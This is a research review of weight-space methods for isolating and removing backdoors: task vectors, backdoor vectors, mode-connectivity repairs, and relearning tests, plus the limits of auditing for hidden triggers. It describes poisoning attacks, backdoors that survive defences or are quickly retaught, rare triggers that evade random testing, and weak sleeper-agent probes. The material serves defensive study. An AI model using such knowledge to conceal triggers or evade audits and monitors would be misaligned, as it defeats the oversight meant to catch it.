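$$f\Big(x;\, \theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t \tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_t \tau_t) & \text{if } x \in D_t \\ f(x;\, \theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task} \end{cases}$$

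On a task's own inputs, only that task's vector matters. On all other inputs, the model behaves as it did before any fine-tuning. The disentanglement error measures how far two tasks depart from this:

$$\xi(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \sum_{t=1}^{2} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu_t}\Big[\text{dist}\big(f(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_t \tau_t),\; f(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_1 \tau_1 + \alpha_2 \tau_2)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the distribution of inputs for task $t$. For a classifier, the distance is 1 when the two models choose different labels and 0 when they agree, so the error lies between 0 and 2.

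The definition doesn't specify where in the network the changes are. Two task vectors can alter every weight and still have an error of zero, as in the two-weight model. This separation is weaker than that of a module, which occupies particular weights, but a researcher who knows which direction to subtract can still damage one behaviour and spare the other.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the idea on CLIP, a family of models that match images to written descriptions. They fine-tuned copies on eight tasks, such as recognising cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. Adding all eight task vectors to the smallest model raised its average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%, about three quarters of what the separately fine-tuned copies achieved. Subtracting one vector cut accuracy on its task from 48.4% to 24.0% on average, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general test, fell from 63.4% to 60.7%.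 The tasks are therefore partly separate but interfere with each other.

An obvious explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network responds to them almost linearly. The effects of different task vectors would then simply add up:

$$\text{change in output} \approx \tau \cdot g(x)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gradient of the original model's output on input $x$ with respect to its weights. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied the same eight vectors to the linear approximation, accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 71.4% for the full network, so the nonlinear part of the network matters too. But when they fine-tuned the linear approximation itself, the tasks became easier to separate. Adding the resulting vectors gave 76.5% accuracy, and subtracting one reduced accuracy on its task to 10.9%.

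The separation seems to depend on pretraining. Networks trained from random weights averaged 48.5% accuracy when they learned the tasks one at a time, but adding their task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as guessing. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard, 2024) found low disentanglement error in several other pretrained image models. However, the best coefficients for those models were mostly 0.05 or less, and adding the vectors improved accuracy by at most about three percentage points over training a new final layer for each task. At such small coefficients, an error near zero is weak evidence of disentanglement, because two models whose weights have barely changed from the same starting point will agree on almost everything.

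Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, give a more precise account of when the property holds. Under the linear approximation, the vector for task $j$ leaves task $t$ alone exactly when

$$\tau_j \cdot g(x) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in D_t$$

In the two-weight model, the gradient is the input, and $(3, -3) \cdot (1, 1) = 0$, so the condition holds. Liu and colleagues prove that it holds whenever two tasks rely on entirely different internal features. They acknowledge that this rarely happens in practice, since most tasks share some features. The condition can also hold without this separation, since tasks A and B both use both weights and still don't interfere.

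They also prove that such specialisation would make the corresponding columns of the weight matrices perpendicular, and find that the columns in CLIP are close to perpendicular. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because random vectors with hundreds of entries are also nearly perpendicular.

Their training penalty, which pushes the columns of each weight change towards being perpendicular, is more useful. In the largest CLIP model, it raised accuracy after adding eight task vectors from 84.1% to 88.2%. Accuracy relative to the separately fine-tuned models rose from 89% to 100%, but part of that rise comes from weaker single-task models. The figures imply that the separate models averaged roughly 94% without the penalty and 88% with it.

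### A backdoor shares its inputs with normal behaviour

Photographs of cars and photographs of handwritten digits are clearly different inputs. A backdoor is a harder case, because a triggered input is the clean input with a trigger added. The sets of clean and triggered inputs don't overlap, but nearly all the features the network uses for one are present in the other.

In the two-weight model, let task A be the normal task and let $\tau_B$ be the backdoor. A triggered input is then the sum of the two kinds of input, $(2, 0)$. The model outputs 16 on it with $\tau_B$ alone and 18 with both vectors, so the normal task's vector affects triggered inputs and the property fails. This failure can go undetected in a classifier. If the classifier picks the attacker's label whenever the output exceeds 15, both models give that label and the measured error is zero. A language model has no such margin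 for most of what it writes, because small changes in its scores can lead to different text.

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, treated clean and triggered images as two tasks and tested whether CLIP separates them. They planted backdoors by poisoning 3% of the training images with a visible patch, faint noise over the whole image, or a slight warp. To estimate the backdoor's direction, they took the backdoored weights $\theta_b$ and fine-tuned them further on 2,000 triggered images with the attacker's label, which gave weights $\theta_{b+t}$. They then subtracted the change:

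$$\hat\tau_t = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b, \qquad \hat\theta_c = \theta_b - \alpha\hat\tau_t$$

Removing the backdoor starts with training it in more deeply. This extra training shows which way the weights move when the backdoor is the only thing to learn, and the subtraction then moves them the opposite way. The table gives the results on ImageNet.

| Trigger | Attack success before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
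|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 93.6% | 2.0% | 67.2% | 63.9% |
| Noise | 99.9% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Warp | 99.9% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 65.8% |

Across all the datasets, the models kept about 96% of their clean accuracy after the subtraction. That figure overstates how clean the separation was, because CLIP already scored 59.6% on ImageNet before fine-tuning. For the patch, fine-tuning added 7.6 points and the subtraction removed 3.4 of them, more than 40% of what the model had learned from the clean images. For the noise and the warp, the subtraction removed about a fifth of the gain.

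Abdelraheem and colleagues also measured the disentanglement error directly and found it low over a wide range of coefficients. They defined the clean task vector as the weight change from fine-tuning minus the trigger vector. Adding this vector to the original CLIP at full strength therefore gives the repaired model, so half of the test mostly repeats the accuracy comparison. The more informative half tests whether adding the trigger vector alone to a CLIP model that never learned the clean task makes the model assign triggered images the attacker's label.

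Even a perfect result would not show that the backdoor has its own machinery. The original CLIP can already recognise patches and produce every label, so the trigger vector may only connect these two abilities. Such a connection would pass both halves of the test even if the backdoor otherwise used the same machinery as normal behaviour.

### Subtracting a clean model from a backdoored one

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, isolate a backdoor in a more direct way. They fine-tune one copy of CLIP on clean data and another on the same task with poisoned data, then take the difference:

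$$\text{BV} = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

Subtracting the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's should mostly cancel out the ordinary task, leaving the backdoor vector. When $\lambda$ times this vector was added to the clean model, attack success rose steeply as $\lambda$ grew, while accuracy on clean images stayed about the same. At $\lambda = 1$ the result is the backdoored model by definition, so the new information comes from values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

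Backdoor vectors can also strengthen one another. Pawlak and colleagues planted one backdoor weakly and then added the vector from a second. Attack success rose a great deal when the two backdoors differed only in random seed or in the patch's position in the image, and less when they had different target labels or came from different tasks. Much of a backdoor vector therefore seems to encode a general link from a patch to a label, and the rest depends on the specific label and task.

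Abdelraheem and colleagues found better transfer when they subtracted. Subtracting a trigger vector taken from a backdoored ImageNet model cut attack success from 91.2% to 1.0% in a model with the same patch but a different target label and task. The two results probably differ because a vector that strengthens an attack has to push triggered images towards the right label, while one that weakens it only has to stop the patch from overriding the rest of the image. With the noise trigger, the same kind of transfer did much more harm to ordinary accuracy, which fell from 74.8% to 62.9%.

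Pawlak and colleagues built a defence on this kind of transfer. It is for model merging, where a developer averages several people's fine-tuned models and one contributor may be an attacker. The defender, who knows nothing about the attacker's trigger, creates a backdoor triggered by a plain white square, computes its vector and subtracts that vector from the merged model.

| Attack on a merger of ten models | Attack success | After subtracting the white-square vector |
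|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR100 | 27.3% | 20.7% |
| Standard, ImageNet100 | 84.0% | 66.8% |
| Strengthened, CIFAR100 | 97.2% | 94.7% |
| Strengthened, ImageNet100 | 99.99% | 99.83% |

A larger subtraction brought the standard attacks down to 11.1% and 50.7% and reduced clean accuracy by about 0.7 points. This is a meaningful reduction for a defence that makes so few assumptions, but much of the backdoor remains, and Pawlak and colleagues describe the method as a simple baseline. In related work on language models, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) removes one of eight planted backdoors at a time and measures the effect on the others.

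To strengthen the attack, Pawlak and colleagues added up five backdoor vectors and kept only the weights whose changes had the same sign in all five. The attack then succeeded 97.2% of the time on CIFAR100, compared with 35.9% when they kept an equal number of weights at random. The backdoor thus depends more on some weights than on others. But changes with matching signs also produce larger sums, so the consistent weights may matter because they changed more, not because they form a distinct part of the backdoor vector.

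The attacks in the table also exploit weaknesses that CLIP had before fine-tuning. The attacker optimises the patch against these weaknesses, and such patches still work on merged models built without any poisoned model. Subtracting a vector that describes only the fine-tuning can't be expected to remove them.

### When there is no clean copy

Computing a backdoor vector requires a clean model trained on the same task, which someone who downloads a suspicious model will rarely have. They may have the public model it started from, but the difference between the two contains everything the model learned in fine-tuning, not just the backdoor. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses this difference in language models. It splits the change in each weight matrix into its main directions, assumes these encode the main abilities fine-tuning added, and uses them to monitor and steer the fine-tuned model.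 But if the backdoor is a small part of the training, its direction may not be among the largest.

Quantization rounds a model's weights to save memory, and an attacker can train a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once rounded. This case is unusual because the user has both the original model and the rounded one. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) treats the change caused by rounding as a task vector and counteracts it with arithmetic. Rounding triggers the bad behaviour, rather than anything in the input, so the problem of overlapping inputs takes a different form, in which the same prompt or image produces good behaviour before rounding and bad behaviour after it.

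Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, argue that subtracting in weight space damages normal performance because the weights that matter for the backdoor also matter for ordinary tasks. They train an extra "anti-backdoor" model instead and blend it with the suspicious merged one:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta\theta_{\text{merged}} + \alpha\,\Delta\theta_{\text{anti}}$$

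Zhu and colleagues blend the models' weights, but they design the extra model's training around the network's internal features. They rely on earlier evidence that, when two models start from the same pretrained weights, averaging their weights roughly averages their features at every layer. They learn small additions to the input that disturb the features much as a trigger would, then train the extra model to keep its normal answers despite them. If the features do average, this protection should hold for every blend of the two models.

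They also derive a limit on how far the averaged features can stray. If $\lambda$ bounds the curvature of the network's response and $\delta$ is the difference between the two sets of weights, the gap is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\lambda\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

The limit is loosest for an even blend and grows with the square of the distance, so the method is better justified when neither model has moved far. Zhu and colleagues report that the method suppresses backdoors well with both full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters. Some of this suppression may be dilution, since the factor $1-\alpha$ shrinks the backdoor along with everything else in the merged model.

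Nearly all the work on disentanglement and on backdoor vectors is about CLIP and other image classifiers. Pawlak and colleagues say it is not yet known whether their results apply to large language models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that task arithmetic also relies on linear mode connectivity between the fine-tuned models, which has to be checked separately.

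### Behavioural directions in language models

The best comparison of weight directions in language models is *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026), which tested three kinds of direction for evil, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (flattering the user) in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The first is a plain task vector from a model fine-tuned to show the trait. The second is contrastive weight steering, devised by Fierro and Roger, which subtracts the weights of a model fine-tuned to show the opposite trait from those of the first model. This cancels changes that both fine-tuning runs share, much as subtracting a clean copy does for a backdoor vector.

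The third kind needs no fine-tuning. Perin and colleagues start from an ordinary steering vector $s$, scaled to length 1, and write it into a weight matrix:

$$W \leftarrow W + \alpha\, s\, r^\top$$

Like a rank-1 adapter, this change always pushes the matrix's output along $s$, with a strength that depends on the input. The vector $r$ combines the main input directions of $W$, with signs chosen so that the push is positive for the average input.

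All three methods can add a trait. Llama's evil score rose from 0 to 96 out of 100 with the plain task vector, to 91 with contrastive steering and to 63 with the training-free vector. Adding the steering vector to the activations in the usual way raised it only to 14.

The subtraction test is closer to the problem of a hidden behaviour, because Perin and colleagues used system prompts that tell the model to show the trait. The prompt acts as a trigger, and without it the original models score between 0 and 17. The table shows how all three traits changed when they subtracted one training-free vector at a time.

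| Vector subtracted | Llama: evil | Llama: hallucination | Llama: sycophancy | Qwen: evil | Qwen: hallucination | Qwen: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 69.9 | 79.9 | 64.7 |
| Evil | 0.5 | 93.8 | 71.3 | 0.2 | 69.8 | 37.5 |
| Hallucination | 26.2 | 1.9 | 50.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| Sycophancy | 63.3 | 89.3 | 14.6 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 3.1 |

Subtracting each vector nearly eliminates its own trait, though some sycophancy remains in Llama. But the traits are still closely entangled. Subtracting the evil vector leaves hallucination almost intact, while subtracting the hallucination vector removes most of the evil in Llama and all of it in Qwen. Someone who tested only the evil vector would have concluded that the two traits were separate.

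The hallucination vector may have wide effects because subtracting it makes the model less willing to follow any system prompt that asks for bad behaviour. Subtracting it raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA only from 37.6% to 39.2%, so it changed the prompted behaviour far more than the model's general honesty. Testing whether the edited models still follow harmless system prompts, such as a request to answer as a pirate, would help distinguish these explanations.

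Interference was worse when Perin and colleagues subtracted several vectors at once. In Llama, subtracting any one of the plain task vectors left accuracy on school mathematics above 75%, close to the original 77%, but subtracting all three reduced it to 33%. Subtracting the hallucination vector alone lowered the hallucination score to 26, but the score was 45 when they subtracted the other two as well. Disentangled vectors would have left mathematics unaffected and the hallucination score at 26. The training-free vectors combined much better in Llama, where mathematics accuracy was 79% with all three subtracted, although in Qwen it dropped from 79% to 70%.

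Subtracting contrastive steering's hallucination vector from Llama lowered the model's mathematics score to 0.3%, while its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 68% to 64%. Cancelling the changes shared by two fine-tuning runs evidently does not ensure that the remaining changes are specific to the trait.

For actual backdoors in language models, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) finds that a single direction in the activations can represent the triggered behaviour, and that an edit to the weights can stop the model from writing along it. For a direction $b$ of length 1, the basic edit is

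$$W \leftarrow (I - bb^\top)\,W$$

The backdoor's direction correlates with the directions that control refusal. At a cosine similarity of 0.6, for example, removing the backdoor's direction would also remove 36% of the refusal signal, and the repaired model would be more likely to answer dangerous requests even without a trigger. The paper's method therefore edits one layer after another and preserves the component along the refusal directions. Across six attacks on two model families, it achieved the lowest attack success rates of the methods compared, and it removed a code-injection backdoor completely with little loss of ability or safety. However, the method requires information about the trigger.

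## What do paths between models reveal about their mechanisms?

Adding a task vector moves a model in a straight line through weight space, which is useful only if the models along that line still work. Two trained models are mode connected if a continuous path through weight space joins them and every model on it has low loss. Researchers have used such paths to judge whether two models solve a task the same way and to remove backdoors.

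The simplest path is a straight line. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of the two models, the points between them are

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_A + \lambda\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

The loss barrier is the most by which the loss on this line exceeds the same blend of the losses at its ends:

$$B = \max_{\lambda}\Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta(\lambda)) - (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\Big]$$

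Two models that perform about equally well are linearly mode connected if this barrier is close to zero. *BUMP* (2026) instead subtracts the plain average of the two models' losses, which gives the same barrier when those losses are equal.

A barrier can separate two models that compute exactly the same function. For example, a network with two hidden neurons that outputs $\max(0, u_1x) + \max(0, u_2x)$ computes $|x|$ when its weights $(u_1, u_2)$ are $(1, -1)$. It also computes $|x|$ when they are $(-1, 1)$, because this only swaps the two neurons. Halfway between these settings, both weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input.

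Researchers therefore try to match up the neurons of the two models before they interpolate. In one comparison of small vision transformers in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025), matching reduced the average barrier from 0.37 to 0.04. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that using different optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, can also lead to solutions with a barrier between them.

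### Barriers and the features a model uses

Once researchers have ruled out such causes, a barrier may show that two models rely on different features of the input. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added a small box to some training images, and the box's position indicated the class. The models learned to rely on the box, and the researchers then fine-tuned them on images without boxes.

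At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned model usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still followed the box when one was present. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the model ignored the box. When every original training image had contained a box, a barrier appeared even at a small learning rate. Those models had learned nothing about the photographs themselves, so fine-tuning had to teach them something new.

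Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models rely on different features if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after their neurons are matched. They prove this only for a network with one hidden layer trained on simplified data.

They also turned the conjecture into a fine-tuning method. One extra term in the loss creates a barrier between the new model and the original, and another makes the model represent images similarly whether or not they have boxes. To test the method, they replaced the photograph behind each box with a random one and counted how often the model still chose the class the box indicated. The table gives the results for models whose original training data had boxes on 70% of images.

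| Fine-tuning on images without boxes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| With both extra terms | 8.6% | 21.2% |
| Without the barrier term | 18.6% | 88.9% |
| Without the representation term | 8.3% | 25.5% |

The barrier term was essential on CIFAR-100 and helped on CIFAR-10, which supports the conjecture. However, the method measures the barrier on images with boxes, so the term directly penalises nearby models that classify those images well. This penalty may explain the term's success as much as the barrier does. On another dataset, some models trained without the representation term learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated, so creating a barrier doesn't determine which features replace the old ones.

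The converse of the conjecture is false. Suppose that background $b$ and shape $s$ are always equal in the training images, and that a model outputs $w_1 b + w_2 s$. The weights $(1, 0)$ use only the background and $(0, 1)$ only the shape, but every point on the line between them gives the right answer on those images. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such cases and suggest that they arise when the two features are about equally complex. A straight path is therefore only suggestive evidence that two models work alike.

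"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" calls two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' losses unchanged. This definition only compares behaviour, so it doesn't show whether either model is structurally partitioned.

### Why a curved path says so little

Lubana and colleagues also show, using earlier theorems, that any two good solutions in a large enough network have a continuous low-loss path between them, even if they use completely different features. To see why in a simplified case, suppose model A uses only one half of its hidden neurons and model B uses only the other half, with the outgoing weights of the unused neurons set to zero.

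Starting from A, first give the idle neurons the incoming weights that B uses. The output stays the same, because their outgoing weights are still zero. Then reduce A's outgoing weights while increasing B's, so that the output becomes

$$f_s(x) = (1-s)\,f_A(x) + s\,f_B(x)$$

For the usual loss functions, the loss of this blend is never higher than the same blend of the two losses. Once $s$ reaches 1, the neurons that A used no longer affect the output, so their weights can be changed to those in B. The path replaces one mechanism with another in three straight sections, without crossing a loss barrier.

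Lubana and colleagues easily found curves between models that used the box and models that didn't, but they found no straight paths. Accuracy stayed high along the curves on the kind of data used to find them, but not when the researchers changed or removed the box. A curve can therefore have no barriers on one dataset while the models along it change how they respond to other inputs.

### Paths that lose a backdoor

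This freedom to change can be useful when the behaviour that changes is a backdoor. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, trained pairs of image classifiers on data in which 10% of the images had a white block in one corner and the attacker's label. They then joined each pair with a curve:

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\,w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2\,w_2$$

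Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two backdoored models. The researchers trained only $\theta$, which sets the bend of the curve, to lower the curve's average loss on a small number of clean images. For each dataset, they picked one model near the start of the curve, at $t = 0.1$ for CIFAR-10 and $t = 0.2$ for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table compares this model with a backdoored model fine-tuned on the same clean images.

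| Dataset and clean images | Path: accuracy | Path: attack success | Fine-tuning: accuracy | Fine-tuning: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 | 88% | 1.1% | 84% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 63% | 2.5% | 46% | 2.8% |
| SVHN, 2,500 | 96% | 2.5% | 96% | 14% |
| SVHN, 250 | 89% | 4.3% | 89% | 63% |

Before the repair, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time. Random changes to the weights did not have the same effect as the repair. In the CIFAR-10 models, adding noise on the scale of the difference between the two models reduced accuracy to 21–24% and left attack success above 90%. The method also worked against an attacker who knew about it and had trained a whole curve of backdoored models before releasing the two models at its ends.

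At $t = 0.1$, the formula gives the first backdoored model a weight of 0.81, the trained bend 0.18 and the second backdoored model 0.01. A fairly small contribution from the bend was enough to disable the backdoor. This shows that the classifier can work without its backdoor, but it doesn't show how the network was organised, because deleting a separate module and blocking a gate would both produce the same result.

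The method did much worse in a later test. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) drew a curve from a single backdoored model to a lightly fine-tuned copy of it, a version Zhao and colleagues had also proposed for users with only one model. It still removed a patch backdoor from a CIFAR-10 model, but it had almost no effect on several subtler attacks. Peng and colleagues think this is because the two models are so close in weight space that the backdoor works everywhere between them.

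Their solution was to copy the backdoored model and reorder the copy's neurons so that they match the original's as badly as possible. The copy gives exactly the same outputs but is far from the original in weight space. Models on a curve between the two, trained only on clean images, lose the backdoor and some accuracy. To recover the accuracy, the method realigns the neurons of a model on this curve with the original's and trains a second curve. Three rounds of this gave the following results, where each cell shows attack success and then clean accuracy.

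| Dataset and trigger | No defence | Curve to a fine-tuned copy | Shuffled neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 88.7%, 92.6% | 7.6%, 92.2% | 1.9%, 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, faint overlay | 99.6%, 93.7% | 99.0%, 93.2% | 10.5%, 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10, invisible pattern | 94.9%, 93.3% | 92.1%, 92.9% | 2.2%, 89.4% |
| ImageNet100, faint overlay | 98.0%, 84.9% | 97.6%, 85.0% | 6.4%, 75.9% |

Accuracy fell by three or four percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by nine in the ImageNet100 case. Peng and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, shuffling raises an upper bound on the loss along the curve. The actual loss on triggered images can be far below this bound, so raising the bound doesn't guarantee a higher loss. The evidence that the method works is therefore mainly experimental.

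The shuffled copy is the same network with its neurons reordered, so the two ends of the first curve have identical mechanisms, but the backdoor still disappears between them. Losing a behaviour partway along a path therefore doesn't imply that the two ends produce it differently.

### Teaching the backdoor again

A repaired network may also retain more of its backdoor than its low attack success suggests. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested this by trying to reteach repaired image classifiers their old backdoors. They fine-tuned each classifier for five passes over 1,000 images, most of them clean and a few triggered and given the attacker's label. There were fewer than 1% as many triggered images as were used to plant the backdoor.

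All the ordinary defences they tested failed. Retraining on 1,000 images brought attack success back to about 82% on average for a leading pruning method and 85% for a leading fine-tuning method. A model that had never had the backdoor barely learned it from the same images. Models repaired by training on images with the true trigger and correct labels also stayed resistant. In one set of CIFAR-10 models, their attack success rose only from 1.3% to 2.2%.

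A small calculation shows why fast relearning suggests that part of the mechanism survived. Suppose the strength of a backdoor is $d \cdot o$, where $d$ is how strongly the network detects the trigger and $o$ is how strongly that detection affects the output. Training that follows the gradient of this product increases it at the rate

$$d^2 + o^2$$

In a clean model, $d$ and $o$ might both start at 0.01, so the rate is 0.0002. If a defence has cut the output link but left the detector intact, then $d = 1$ and $o = 0$. The backdoor's strength is zero, as in a harmless model, but the rate is 1, which is 5,000 times the clean model's rate.

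To find the cause, Min and colleagues interpolated between the backdoored model and each repaired one. At each point they measured the error, meaning the share of triggered images on which the backdoor fails. They report large error barriers and conclude that the backdoored and repaired models lie in separate basins, or regions of low loss.

The standard definition of a barrier compares two models that do about equally well on the same data. These are not barriers in that sense, because the error is near zero at one end of the path and near 100% at the other. It has to rise somewhere in between, whatever has happened to the mechanism.

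The point where the error rises is more informative. On the path back from the model repaired with the true trigger, the backdoor stayed inactive until the blend was more than 80% backdoored model. For the other defences, attack success exceeded 20% somewhat earlier on the path. Min and colleagues conclude that these defences stop too close to the backdoored model. They designed a new defence that calculates each update from a point partway back towards the backdoored model, using reconstructed triggers instead of real ones. With this defence, the attack succeeded about 4.5% of the time after retuning, on the same CIFAR-10 models.

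A repaired model might relearn the backdoor quickly because its weights are close to those of the backdoored model, even if no part of the backdoor, including the detector, still works. The defences could also have made the network easier to retrain in general. Comparison with a clean model doesn't rule this out unless the clean model has been through the same defence, so a clean model treated that way would be a better control.

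It is also unclear why the models repaired with the true trigger remained stable. Training may have erased the detector, or strengthened the correct response to triggered images too much for five passes to reverse. The rapid return of harmful answers after pruning is similarly ambiguous.

In another experiment, Min and colleagues left a repaired model's weights unchanged and trained a small network to alter each image slightly, so that the model would respond as its retrained version did. The alterations raised attack success on triggered images by 66 percentage points on average but had little effect on clean images or on a model that never had a backdoor. This suggests that the repaired weights still contained something the attack could use.

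However, the method partly creates the contrast with the clean model. An early version of the attack also fooled the clean model, so the researchers added a penalty for changes that also fooled a model repaired with the true trigger. Changes trained against one defence still worked on others, with an average attack success rate of 32%, which a quirk of a single repaired model would not easily explain.

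### Connectivity in language models

The backdoor experiments all used image models, as has most other research on connectivity. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) describes the existing evidence as largely confined to classifiers. It adds curved paths for an image generator and for a small model that matches images to text.

Transformers are harder to match than simple networks because there are more ways to rewrite their weights without changing their outputs. For example, an attention head's scores depend on its query and key matrices only through $W_Q W_K^\top$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

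$$(W_Q M)(W_K M^{-\top})^\top = W_Q W_K^\top$$

so infinitely many pairs of matrices give the same scores. By allowing for such symmetries, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, found straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, let both models adjust towards each other. The barriers almost vanished for language models with 160 million weights and were small for models with billions.

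These results make it risky to infer different mechanisms from a barrier between two transformers. The barrier may remain only because the search for a match was not good enough.

Models fine-tuned from the same original usually need no matching because, according to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, they tend to stay in the same basin. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found only moderate barriers, below 0.35, between language models with low-rank adapters, even after training long enough to overfit. Models that behave quite differently can also be connected. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) interpolates between a model that answers directly and one that reasons at length, and the models in between work well. Finding no barrier between a backdoored language model and its original would therefore be unsurprising and would be weak evidence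 about how the backdoor works.

Barriers sometimes appear between fine-tuned language models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied copies of BERT, an older language model, that differed only in their random seed. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the copies fell into two groups, with straight low-loss paths within each group and barriers between the groups. Copies in the smaller group mostly compared words, so they might accept that "the cat scared the dog" follows from "the dog scared the cat". The larger group was more sensitive to grammar.

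This is the closest language-model evidence for the conjecture that a barrier between two models means they use different features. But the groups also differed in accuracy on ordinary test data, so the barriers may partly reflect how well the copies had learned the task. The copies were classifiers with no planted trigger, and each followed one broad strategy instead of switching between two.

No published study appears to have examined mode connectivity in conditionally trained language models. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code and then on harmless chat would be good candidates. Researchers could interpolate between the versions before and after the chat training and measure misalignment separately on prompts with and without coding cues. If misalignment disappeared early in the interpolation on ordinary prompts but persisted on prompts with coding cues, the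 chat training would be weakening misalignment at different rates in the two contexts.

Even that result would be only indirect evidence about whether a network has separate parts for its sub-policies, because connectivity compares two networks rather than describing the structure of one. A network with two modules could have a straight, barrier-free path to the model it was fine-tuned from, and so could a network with one shared mechanism and a gate.

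Resetting only some of the weights to their original values would be more informative, but that would be a form of selective damage, and the path between the models would add little to it.

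## How can an auditor find a behaviour that tests do not trigger?

An auditor can test a model only on prompts that someone has thought to write. Suppose that a share $q$ of realistic prompts contains the trigger, and that the model misbehaves on a share $r$ of those. The chance that $n$ random prompts all miss the behaviour is

$$(1 - qr)^n \approx e^{-nqr}$$

If one prompt in 10,000 carries the trigger and the behaviour always follows, 10,000 tests miss it 37% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 30,000 tests. Accidental triggers are harder to catch because they work less reliably. For the GPT-4o model trained on poisoned recipes, $r$ was only 8.7% on prompts about a fishing trip, so if one prompt in 10,000 mentioned such a trip, 10,000 tests would miss the problem 92% of the time. Random testing has almost no chance of finding a password, since there are about 209 billion strings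 of eight lower-case letters.

The auditor also has to recognise the bad answer. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 10,000 tests produce about 100 false alarms for each real case. Adding likely cues to the prompts makes the behaviour easier to find, as it did for conditional misalignment, but only if the auditor guesses the right cue.

### What the internals might give away

Each hypothesis about a model's structure suggests a different place to look. A separate module would be present in the weights even while dormant, and it might look different from the surrounding weights. Khilar's small models did carry a readable trace of their trigger in the weights. Shared machinery with a gate may leave less to find in the weights, but if the gate activates a familiar persona, a probe for that persona should respond whenever the trigger appears. Such a probe could miss a mixed arrangement,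 much as a language probe missed Gaperon's French trigger in the middle layers. Comparing whole activations might still detect the arrangement, because the comparison doesn't require knowing which direction to probe.

Many published detectors work before the model has written anything, but only if the trigger is in the prompt. That is enough for screening users' prompts after release. An auditor working before release must first find a prompt that contains the trigger.

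### Detectors that need the trigger in the prompt

Anthropic's 2024 probe for sleeper agents belongs to this group. It worked across several base models, triggers and training methods, both on models that wrote vulnerable code and on models that insulted the user. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that such a filter is meant to flag danger, not to explain the mechanism behind it.

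Later results were much weaker. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on a range of backdoors in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Two versions of the probe had average AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. Part of the drop probably comes from the choice of backdoors. Some made the model refuse harmless requests or misjudge the sentiment of a text, and there is little reason to expect a direction learned from questions about misbehaviour to detect them.

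Mahmoud and colleagues did somewhat better with SAE features. They trained a classifier on the ten features that changed most in one backdoored model, then applied it to other backdoors without retraining. Its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81. The best single feature reached 0.70 to 0.87, but an auditor would not know in advance which feature that was. At these levels, a monitor that caught most triggered prompts would also flag many ordinary ones.

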